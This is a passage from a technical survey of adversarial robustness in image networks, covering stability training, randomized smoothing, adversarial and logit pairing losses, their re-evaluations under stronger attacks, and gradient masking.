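The clearest gain is 6.8 points at JPEG quality 10, with no loss of accuracy on the original pictures. The network had trained on independent noise at each pixel, so some of its stability carried over to a different kind of change. The gains in search are about 1% or less. The stabilised network scored higher on JPEG copies and crops than the ordinary network did on the originals, but this was not true for thumbnails, although Zheng and colleagues write that it held for altered images.

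Large modern networks still have this problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP networks, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, and DINOv2 networks, which Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images. JPEG compression reduced the ImageNet accuracy of one CLIP network from 68.4% to 65.1%, and a blur that imitates frosted glass reduced it to 59.0%. For a large DINOv2 network, the same changes reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 84.6% and 82.9% respectively.

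Liu and colleagues improved the CLIP network with a close relative of stability training that needs no labels at all. With $f$ for the original network and $f'$ for the new one, they minimised the average of

$$-\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls an image and its altered copy together. The second keeps the embedding of each clean image close to its original position, which also rules out collapse. After training on 20,000 images and their JPEG-compressed copies, the embeddings of compressed copies lay closer to those of the originals, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. With $\lambda = 0$, the network became stable but less useful.

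Neither team tested its stabilised network on adversarial examples, although Ian Goodfellow, one of Zheng's co-authors, had helped to discover them. Liu and colleagues left such examples to future work. Like FaceNet's JPEG test, these experiments measured tolerance of changes not designed to mislead the network.

### Do crops and recolourings protect against attacks?

Self-supervised networks learn to give similar embeddings to crops that differ in most of their pixels, so they might also resist much smaller changes. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven such networks and one trained on ImageNet's labels. All eight were ResNet-50s with 23.5 million weights, trained on the same 1.28 million images. A linear classifier on top of each frozen self-supervised network turned its output into a class.

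They ran 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each picture and 16 that compute a single "universal" change meant to work on many. The table includes two settings of the PGD attack, each with 40 steps, and the paper gives their budgets as 0.25 and 1 without a unit. The results make sense only on the 0 to 255 scale, where a budget of 1 lets the attacker change each pixel value by one level. That is an eighth of the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

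| Network | Safeguard against collapse | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.25 | PGD, budget 1 | Average relative drop, all 34 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Negatives | 74.6% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 46% |
| SimCLR | Negatives | 68.9% | 26.8% | 0.2% | 53% |
| BYOL | Predictor and a slowly updated copy | 74.6% | 39.8% | 0.5% | 48% |
| DINO | Two differing copies | 75.3% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 55% |
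| SwAV | Clustering | 75.3% | 26.7% | 0.1% | 57% |
| Barlow Twins | Penalty on correlation | 71.2% | 42.6% | 1.2% | 49% |
| VICReg | Penalty on correlation | 71.3% | 42.6% | 1.2% | 48% |
| Labelled classes | Labels | 76.1% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 55% |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are generally more robust on ImageNet. Averaged over all the attacks, five of the seven lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the network trained with labels. But that average includes some very weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and left every network within 3 points of its clean accuracy. A real attacker would choose the strongest attack available, and PGD with a budget of one level left no network with more than 1.2% accuracy.

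The networks differ more at a quarter of a level, but the safeguard against collapse doesn't explain the differences. MoCo v3 and SimCLR both prevent collapse with the InfoNCE loss, yet MoCo v3 kept 42.6% accuracy and SimCLR only 26.8%. The choice of alterations also had little effect. Under attacks on individual pictures, the standard version of BYOL lost an average of 56% of its accuracy, compared with 60% for a version trained without colour changes and 60% for one trained only with crops and colour changes.

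In other tasks, even this modest advantage mostly disappeared. When the frozen networks were used to outline objects in photographs, attacks reduced the usual score by 73% to 76% for the self-supervised networks and by 78% for the network trained with labels.

The study did not include a network trained on photographs of individual people. The closest comparison is the network trained with labelled classes, because its training also groups pictures that differ in almost every pixel. Its accuracy fell to 0.3% at a perturbation budget of one level. This is only indirect evidence about face recognition, but it gives no reason to expect that learning to recognise a person across poses also protects against tiny pixel changes.

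### Average-case and worst-case stability

Stability training reduces an average over random noise,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\eta)\big)\Big],$$

whereas resistance to an attacker depends on the worst change within the budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first can be tiny while the second is large, because an image has so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the noise added to each value has $\sigma = 0.06$, as in an example from Zheng and colleagues, and a classifier has a flat boundary between two classes that lies $3\sigma = 0.18$ from the picture. Noise reaches the boundary only if its component towards the boundary exceeds three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 tries, so the classifier is very stable under noise.

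An attacker can reach the boundary with a change of length 0.18 by moving straight towards it. The noise has a typical length of $0.06\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 23$, about 130 times as long, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary, so training on random noise would rarely reveal this weakness. If every pixel value affects the classifier equally, the attacker needs to change only about 12% of the values, each by one level out of 255.

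Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that, with $d$ pixel values and a flat boundary, a change in a random direction usually has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary. In the example, $\sqrt d$ is about 388. The result also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and their estimates closely matched measurements on deep networks.

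Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor is then $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one, which is far shorter than random noise would have to be.

Stability under noise is hard to achieve on new images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise ($\sigma = 0.15$) reached 99.9% accuracy on training pictures with that noise, but only 77.5% on test pictures with the same noise. An ordinary network reached 95% on clean test pictures.

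### A limited guarantee from randomized smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against attacks if the system also adds it when classifying new pictures. Randomized smoothing runs a classifier $f$ on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

If an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, all of the possible noisy copies shift by $\delta$ as well. When $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds of copies overlap so much that the vote can't change by a large amount, however irregular the classifier is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how far this argument goes. If the leading class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, the answer stays the same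 for every change of length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 99% and 1%, $R$ is 1.16. With shares of 80% and 20%, it is only 0.42. No larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the classifier, because a classifier with a flat boundary could have exactly these shares and change its answer just beyond $R$.

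The guarantee grows as more of the noisy copies agree, and stability training encourages this agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, combined the two methods by training a classifier with the stability loss of Zheng and colleagues and then adding noise at test time. Their formula for the radius predates that of Cohen and colleagues and is more conservative, giving about 0.95 instead of 1.16 in the first example.

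On MNIST, with $\sigma = 0.7$, the combined method guaranteed at least 51% accuracy against every change of length up to 1.4. Li and colleagues also compared it with the best earlier method, which builds the guarantee into training and combines several networks. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.14 on the 0 to 1 scale), smoothing gave 65.6% guaranteed accuracy and 80.5% clean accuracy, compared with 58.7% and 68.8% for the earlier method. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, the earlier method had higher guaranteed accuracy (74.6% compared with 69.0%) but lower clean accuracy (81.4% compared with 98.9%).

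The guarantees were considerably weaker when Li and colleagues left out the stability term. They emphasise that the protection comes from the noise at test time, and do not claim that stability training alone resists attacks. When they set $\sigma$ to zero, attacks easily defeated their classifier.

Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy copies with the ordinary classification loss, which makes more sense here than in Zheng and colleagues' search system because the classifier will only ever receive noisy pictures. On ImageNet, they obtained these results:

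| Radius | Guaranteed accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, or 100 pixels by 25. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by one level gives a length of about 1.5, so the guarantee at radius 2.0 covers every attack that changes each value by at most one level. Attacks with that limit left the networks in Çağatan and colleagues' study with at most 1.2% accuracy. The smoothed classifier keeps at least 19%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures is much lower than that of those networks. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a length of about 12, far beyond any radius in the table.

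*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that attacking the smoothed classifier during training raised guaranteed accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5.

Randomized smoothing guarantees only the winning class, so it doesn't limit how far an embedding can move. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), existing methods usually keep this chance below 0.1%, but they have to run the network thousands or tens of thousands of times for each picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. This method is nearly ten times as fast and achieved higher guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

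## Pairing an image with its own adversarial copy

Stability training compares an image with a randomly altered copy, but random noise rarely produces the small changes that do the most harm. The obvious next step was to replace the noisy copy with an adversarial example. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) did this in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, drawing on face recognition. They cite FaceNet and centre loss, which learn high-level similarity from distances between embeddings, and use the same distances for what they call low-level similarity, where two images differ only by small changes to their pixels.

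### From face similarity to pixel similarity

Na and colleagues started from a form of adversarial training in which adversarial examples replace some of the clean images in each batch. The network learns the correct class of every image, but gets no information about which clean image each adversarial example came from. Na and colleagues therefore kept the clean image in the batch alongside its adversarial copy and penalised the distance between their embeddings.

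For a batch of $m$ images, of which $k$ are adversarial copies, the full loss is

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m-k}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\tilde x_i,y_i)\Big)+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\tilde u_i-u_i\|_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the usual classification loss, $\tilde x_i$ is the adversarial copy of image $x_i$, and $\tilde u_i$ and $u_i$ are their embeddings. The first part is a weighted average of the classification losses, and the last sum is the pairing loss. In the main experiments, 64 of the 128 images in a batch were adversarial. Each had 0.3 times the weight of a clean image ($\lambda = 0.3$), and the pairing weight $\lambda_2$ was 0.0001. The pairing loss needs no labels, and the classification loss prevents collapse. The team also tried pairing the outputs of earlier layers, but pairing the last embedding before the classifier worked best.

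The pairing loss has two versions. The bidirectional loss moves both embeddings towards each other, while the pivot loss keeps the clean embedding fixed and moves only the adversarial one towards it. Na and colleagues reasoned that the embedding of a clean image can serve as the correct answer for its adversarial copy. Keeping one embedding fixed in this way is the stop-gradient that SimSiam later relied on.

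Suppose the clean embedding is $(2,0)$ and the adversarial one is $(0.8,0.9)$, so they are 1.5 apart. Suppose also that training can move both points freely and takes one gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the squared distance. The gradient for the adversarial point is $2\times(-1.2,\,0.9)=(-2.4,\,1.8)$, so it moves to $(1.04,0.72)$. With the pivot loss, the clean point stays where it is and the distance falls to 1.2. With the bidirectional loss, the distance falls further, to 0.9, but the clean point also moves to $(1.76,0.18)$, towards a point that the attacker chose.

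In a real network, the same weights produce both embeddings, so a training step that moves the adversarial one will usually shift the clean one a little, even with the pivot loss.

### What pairing gained and lost

Na and colleagues trained only with one-step attacks and tested with iterative ones. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, adversarial training alone gave 60.2% accuracy against the basic iterative method. Adding the bidirectional loss raised this to 88.5%, and the pivot loss raised it to 88.9%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99.5%. The pivot loss also raised the number of images, out of 100, that withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack within the budget from 46 to 82. This attack is slower and searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

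On CIFAR-10, which was harder, the team combined pairing with cascade adversarial training. They had noticed that iterative adversarial examples transfer well between networks trained in the same way. At a budget of 16, examples built on an ordinary network reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 55.8%, but examples built on a second adversarially trained network reduced it to 28.5%. The team therefore trained one network, computed iterative adversarial examples on it, and added these to the training data of a new network.

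The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 110-layer networks. The last column shows how many of 100 images withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Training | Clean | One step, budget 2 | One step, budget 16 | Iterative, budget 2 | Iterative, budget 4 | Carlini–Wagner, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 92.3% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 |
| With pivot loss | 92.3% | 81.6% | 91.6% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 7 |
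| With cascade | 92.3% | 82.6% | 66.7% | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 |
| With both | 91.5% | 82.4% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 15 |

The pivot loss more than doubled accuracy against the iterative attack at a budget of 4, and adding cascade training raised it to 42.5%. Accuracy against one-step attacks fell, which Na and colleagues present as a trade-off of the method.

The drop from 95.2% to 69.1% against one-step attacks is less serious than it looks. The first network's 95.2%, at a budget of 16, is higher than its accuracy on clean images, so the attack was making images easier to classify. Na and colleagues call this label leaking. They found that, for some budgets, moving further in the direction of the one-step attack lowers the loss again, so a large step can overshoot. Cascade training weakens this effect, which may explain much of the drop. The drop also matters less because an attacker would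 choose the iterative attack anyway.

A more serious problem is that the pairing loss makes the embeddings smaller. Halving every embedding cuts every squared distance to a quarter without bringing any image closer to its copy relative to other images. When Na and colleagues plotted two-dimensional embeddings of MNIST digits, the pivot loss had brought adversarial copies closer to their originals but had also shrunk the embeddings as a whole. Increasing the weight on this loss would eventually make the classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda_2$ improved accuracy against iterative attacks but reduced it on clean images, and training diverged when $\lambda_2$ exceeded 0.3. Scaling every embedding to length 1, as FaceNet does, would prevent the network from lowering the loss by shrinking the embeddings.

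### A retest of the method

The iterative attack in these experiments was weak by later standards. At a budget of 4, the team's rule gave five steps of one pixel level each, starting from the original image. Researchers now usually test CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack at twice that budget.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested the method with attacks of at least 100 steps. They measured 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 4 levels. This is far below the 42.5% that Na and colleagues obtained with a five-step attack, but matches what Na and colleagues obtained with the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the same study, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at about twice the budget.

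Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and concluded that seven relied on misleading gradients. The method of Na and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, so its protection appears to be real but small. The retest doesn't show how much of the 15% is due to pairing. Pairing seems to have helped when combined with cascade training, since 15 images withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of 5, but 100 images are too few to measure the effect precisely.

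### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known pairing method came a few months later from Google, where Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) presented it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Logits are the scores, one per class, that a classifier computes just before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Write $z(x)$ for the logits of image $x$. The loss is

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde x_i)\|_2^2 ,$$

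where $J$ is the classification loss on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. This version differs from that of Na and colleagues in comparing logits instead of embeddings, and in using PGD to make the adversarial copies. The gradient moves both members of each pair, as in the bidirectional loss.

Kannan and colleagues explained the purpose of pairing with the example of a cat picture that an attacker has altered so that the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify the altered picture as a cat, but not that it is more similar to the original than to pictures of other cats. The researchers hoped that pairing would supply that information and lead the network to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

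The gains on small images were modest. Accuracy against PGD rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ImageNet result attracted more attention because no earlier defence had kept more than about 1.5% accuracy against strong attacks on that dataset. Training took six days on about 50 processors. At a budget of 16, adversarial training alone reached 3.9% accuracy and pairing reached 27.9%. These attacks used at most ten steps and were targeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

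As a control, Kannan and colleagues paired randomly chosen clean images. These usually belong to different classes, so the loss could pull the logits of a 3 towards those of a 7. This "clean logit pairing" still gave 39.1% accuracy on SVHN without any adversarial training. "Logit squeezing", an even simpler method that only penalises large logits, reached 86.4% on MNIST. Both methods added random noise to the training images. Neither teaches a network which images are alike, so their apparent success should have raised doubts about the tests. Kannan and colleagues instead recommended them for further study as defences that need little computation.

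### The re-evaluations

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first used the original team's test program and found that accuracy dropped considerably when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. Against their own version of PGD, with up to 1,000 steps, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, and the attack produced its chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. When the attack aimed for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

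Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released. The 27.9% came from an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues tested the released residual network, which had almost no robustness.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, ran the attack from many random starting points (up to 10,000 per image on MNIST), and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. They also tested a second released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and trained several networks of their own. The table lists the first measurement or published claim next to the result of the strongest attack.

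| Method | Data | Budget (levels) | Accuracy claimed or first measured | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 16 | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | 76.5 | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | 76.5 | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
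| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 27.0% | 1.7% |

The two methods that need little compute gave essentially no protection. Adversarial logit pairing did better when Mosbach and colleagues combined it with adversarial training from the start. The next table shows accuracy under their strongest attack, with either half or all of the training images adversarial.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
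|---|---|---|---|
| Half adversarial | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial, with pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Pairing added between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points with the half-and-half mixture that Kannan and colleagues had recommended. With adversarial images only, it made no useful difference or did slight harm. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a gap of a point or two means little. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether the remaining gains were real, since an even stronger attack might remove them.

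### Gradient masking

The logit pairing results are a clear case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to them. If training has covered the loss surface with small bumps, PGD can get stuck on top of one, and the image then looks safe.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker controls a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the network makes an error once the loss exceeds 1.2. Let the loss be

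$$\ell(\delta)=\delta+0.3\sin(20\,\delta).$$

At $\delta=1$ the loss is 1.27, so an adversarial example exists. But an attack that starts at 0 and climbs in small steps stops at the first peak, near $\delta=0.09$, where the loss is 0.38. The attack succeeds only if it starts above about 0.86. A single random start therefore fails about 86% of the time, and 30 random starts all fail about 1% of the time.

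Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around real images and found that pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image, so PGD needed more steps to reach the same result. Similar plots by Mosbach and colleagues showed MNIST images for which PGD reached an adversarial example only from a good starting point. For the network trained with logit squeezing, a larger step size and more steps lowered accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.0%, and 10,000 starting points lowered it to 5.0%.

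This effect can arise without anyone designing it. Training lowers the network's loss on adversarial examples, and that loss can fall either because the network becomes robust or because the attack used in training starts to fail. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for a different case, in which the defence's design necessarily hides the gradient. For example, a defence may first pass the image through a step that has no useful derivative, or alter the image at random each time.

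They list several warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker, or an unlimited budget does not bring complete success.

These checks can miss a weakness. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing had 46.7% accuracy against black-box attacks and, as expected, a lower 27.9% against white-box attacks. Running the white-box attack for longer was the simplest way to expose the weakness.

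### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for the defence under study, with full knowledge of how it works. If a standard attack with default settings fails, this shows only that the defence stops that attack. The defence must resist every permitted attack, so a tester needs to find only one that succeeds.

Adapting the attack to logit pairing took only more steps, a better step size and more starting points. Other defences need new attacks. If a defence cleans the image with a procedure that has no derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the procedure normally but replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the approximation can often be a function that returns the image unchanged. If a defence alters the image at random, they average the gradient over many alterations. With these and similar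 techniques, they completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the seventh.

A network trained with a pairing loss on five-step or ten-step attacks needs testing with much longer ones, because it may have learned to resist only short attacks.

### Does pairing mainly shrink the logits?

In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) argued that much of the benefit of adversarial logit pairing comes from keeping logits small rather than from matching an image with its adversarial copy. They offered this as an explanation for the surprising success of clean pairing and squeezing.

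An attack usually lowers the logit of the correct class, say from 8 to 5. The gradient of the pairing loss then pushes the clean image's logit down and the adversarial image's logit up. But the classification loss already pushes the adversarial logit up, and Summers and Dinneen note that this loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing loss. Pairing's main new effect is therefore to push down the clean image's logit for the correct class. For wrong classes the directions are reversed, so the clean image's logits all move closer together.

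Scale gives a second argument. Multiply every logit by a common factor $\gamma$, and the pairing loss for one class becomes

$$\tfrac12\gamma^2(z-\tilde z)^2, \qquad\text{with slope}\qquad \gamma(z-\tilde z)^2 .$$

For positive $\gamma$, the slope is positive unless the logits are equal, which puts downward pressure on $\gamma$ during training. Halving the logits 8 and 5 reduces their squared difference from 9 to 2.25. Na and colleagues had seen the same shrinkage in embeddings.

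Summers and Dinneen found that pairing reduced the variance of the logits on CIFAR-10 from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to ordinary adversarial training recovered slightly more than half of the improvement from pairing, while adding it to pairing made the results worse. This supports the view that shrinking the logits is an important part of the effect, but leaves almost half of the improvement unexplained.

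Small logits alone don't protect a network. Halving all the logits of a trained network leaves every classification unchanged, so the same adversarial examples still work. Any real benefit must come from what the network learns while it is trained to keep its logits small. The experiment measured the improvement with only ten steps of PGD, and squeezing had already given misleadingly good results on this kind of test elsewhere. However, Summers and Dinneen found that pairing kept some advantage on small datasets against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

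### One-way and two-way pairing under AutoAttack

Waseda, Chang and Echizen later tested pairing more thoroughly in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024). They compared one-way and two-way pairing of embeddings, using AutoAttack at a budget of 8. They point out that a two-way loss averages two one-way losses. One, which they call purification, pulls the adversarial embedding towards the clean one. The other, which they call corruption, pulls the clean embedding towards the adversarial one.

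With two-way pairing, the gradients of the pairing and classification losses conflicted for more than 40% of the network's weights. Making the clean embedding a fixed target, as in the pivot loss, greatly reduced the conflict, but the results did not reliably improve until Waseda and colleagues also changed the batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale numbers inside the network according to their average and spread in the current batch. These differ between clean and adversarial images, so the team gave each kind its own normalisation during training.

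| Pairing on CIFAR-10 | Normalisation | Small network: clean | Small network: robust | Large network: clean | Large network: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | Shared | 82.93% | 46.50% | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| One-way | Shared | 82.47% | 45.21% | 86.60% | 42.04% |
| Two-way | Separate | 84.35% | 47.96% | 87.13% | 47.31% |
| One-way | Separate | 85.51% | 49.30% | 88.27% | 47.98% |

Ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 42.42% with the small network and 46.26% with the large one, so simple two-way pairing helped the small network and hurt the large one. The full method, which adds a SimSiam-style predictor and pairs several layers, reached 49.02% and 50.77%. Its clean accuracy was also about 4 to 5 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training. With the small network, the full method was only slightly more robust than TRADES, a related method that pairs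 predictions and reached 48.54%.

These results suggest that pairing can give a real but moderate improvement, and that details such as normalisation matter at least as much as the direction of the pull. They fit the MNIST results of Na and colleagues, where the bidirectional and pivot losses performed almost equally well.

### Adversarial pairs without labels

All of these methods use class labels, both to create the adversarial copy and to prevent collapse. Self-supervised learning can do both without labels. In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) took two randomly altered views of a picture and attacked one of them. The attack raises the InfoNCE loss, so the network matches the attacked view to a different picture.

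The adversarial copy then becomes an additional positive. Let $c_0$ be the cosine between the first view and the second, $c_a$ the cosine between the first view and its adversarial copy, and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ the cosines with other pictures. The main loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{c_0/\tau}+e^{c_a/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau}+e^{c_a/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{c_i/\tau}} .$$

Because the numerator is a sum, one very close positive can make this loss small even if the other positive is far away. To help with this, a second term applies the ordinary InfoNCE loss to the adversarial copy and the second view. The other pictures serve as negatives and prevent collapse.

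Kim and colleagues then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output, using labels. They tested on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, without adversarial copies | 91.25% | 0.63% | 0.07% |
| Adversarial pairs, ordinary linear classifier | 83.71% | 40.27% | 43.56% |
| Adversarial pairs, adversarially trained linear classifier | 80.43% | 47.69% | 45.33% |
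| Adversarial training with labels | 81.63% | 44.50% | 46.76% |

SimCLR had almost no robustness to adversarial attacks when trained with only random crops and colour changes. Training with adversarial pairs made it nearly as robust as supervised adversarial training, slightly ahead with the smaller network and slightly behind with the larger one. The 47.69% also depends on labels, because the last layer was trained on labelled adversarial examples.

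The attack's objective made a large difference. Training on attacks that maximised the squared distance between views gave 40.12%, almost as good as InfoNCE, but attacks on cosine similarity gave only 9.30%. At test time, extending PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%, so this network did not show the sharp decline seen with logit pairing. That is encouraging, but running the same attack for longer is a weaker check than using a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

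In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) used adversarial views to improve accuracy on ordinary images rather than robustness. They observed that in a contrastive loss, each picture's embedding acts like a classifier's weight vector for that picture. Perturbing one picture therefore affects the loss of every other picture in the batch, so a single attack can produce a harder positive for one picture and harder negatives for the rest.

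Their method uses one-step attacks and keeps separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial images. Adding it to SimCLR raised accuracy from 53.79% to 55.52% on CIFAR-100 and from 40.11% to 41.62% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the change was negligible, from 83.27% to 83.32%. These results are for clean images and don't measure resistance to attacks.

### Later work on self-supervised pairing

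Other researchers soon applied Kim and colleagues' approach to MoCo, SwAV and BYOL. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared contrastive training with and without labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, the label-free version was the least robust, but Çağatan and colleagues later found that most self-supervised networks had a slight advantage on ImageNet.

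Of the training schemes Ghofrani and colleagues compared, the one with the highest clean and robust accuracy first trained the network on adversarial pairs without labels, then trained all of its layers on labelled adversarial examples. Training only the last layer on labelled adversarial examples was less effective.

They also measured how similar a network's internal outputs are for clean and adversarial images. These outputs differed greatly after ordinary training and were much more alike after adversarial training, with or without labels. Greater similarity near the end of the network went with greater robustness, but similarity alone does not ensure robustness. In the experiments of Waseda and colleagues, simple two-way pairing gave the small network an average cosine similarity of 0.9985 between clean and adversarial embeddings, the highest of all the methods compared, yet several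 other methods had higher robust accuracy.

*C-LEAD* (2025) applies contrastive learning to adversarial defence, and *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) addresses both training cost and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The early networks of Kim and colleagues kept between 40% and 48% accuracy under PGD, whereas the leading network in Bunzel's data kept about 75% under the stronger AutoAttack. Larger networks and more training data may explain much of the difference.

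## Triplet and centre losses applied to adversarial examples

A pairing loss compares an adversarial example only with the clean image it came from. Triplet and centre losses also use class labels. They pull an adversarial image of a cat towards the cat class, and most also keep it away from every other class.

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) first plotted CIFAR-10 embeddings in two dimensions to see where attacks move them. In an ordinary network, the embeddings of attacked trucks misclassified as birds lay in the middle of those of real birds. Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing moved some of them out, but most still lay among the birds. Mao and colleagues concluded that training should pull attacked trucks towards real trucks and push them away from birds.

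### The argument for compact classes

The case for these losses runs roughly as follows:

1. An attack succeeds only if it moves an image's embedding out of the region that the classifier assigns to its class.
2. If each class is compact and far from the others, the embedding has a long way to go.
3. A longer move in embedding space takes a larger change to the pixels.
4. An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget will therefore fail more often.

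The first statement is true by definition for any classifier that works from the embedding. The second is reasonable for training images, though new images may land outside the clusters. The weak point is the assumption that images far apart in embedding space are also far apart in pixels. Suppose an image is a single pixel $x$ and the network computes $f(x)=1000x$. Changing the pixel by 0.01, which is less than three levels out of 255, moves the embedding by 10.

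Limiting the size of the embeddings doesn't solve this. Suppose pixels below 0.5 belong to a dark class and pixels above 0.5 to a bright one, and let

$$f(x)=\tanh\big(k(x-0.5)\big),$$

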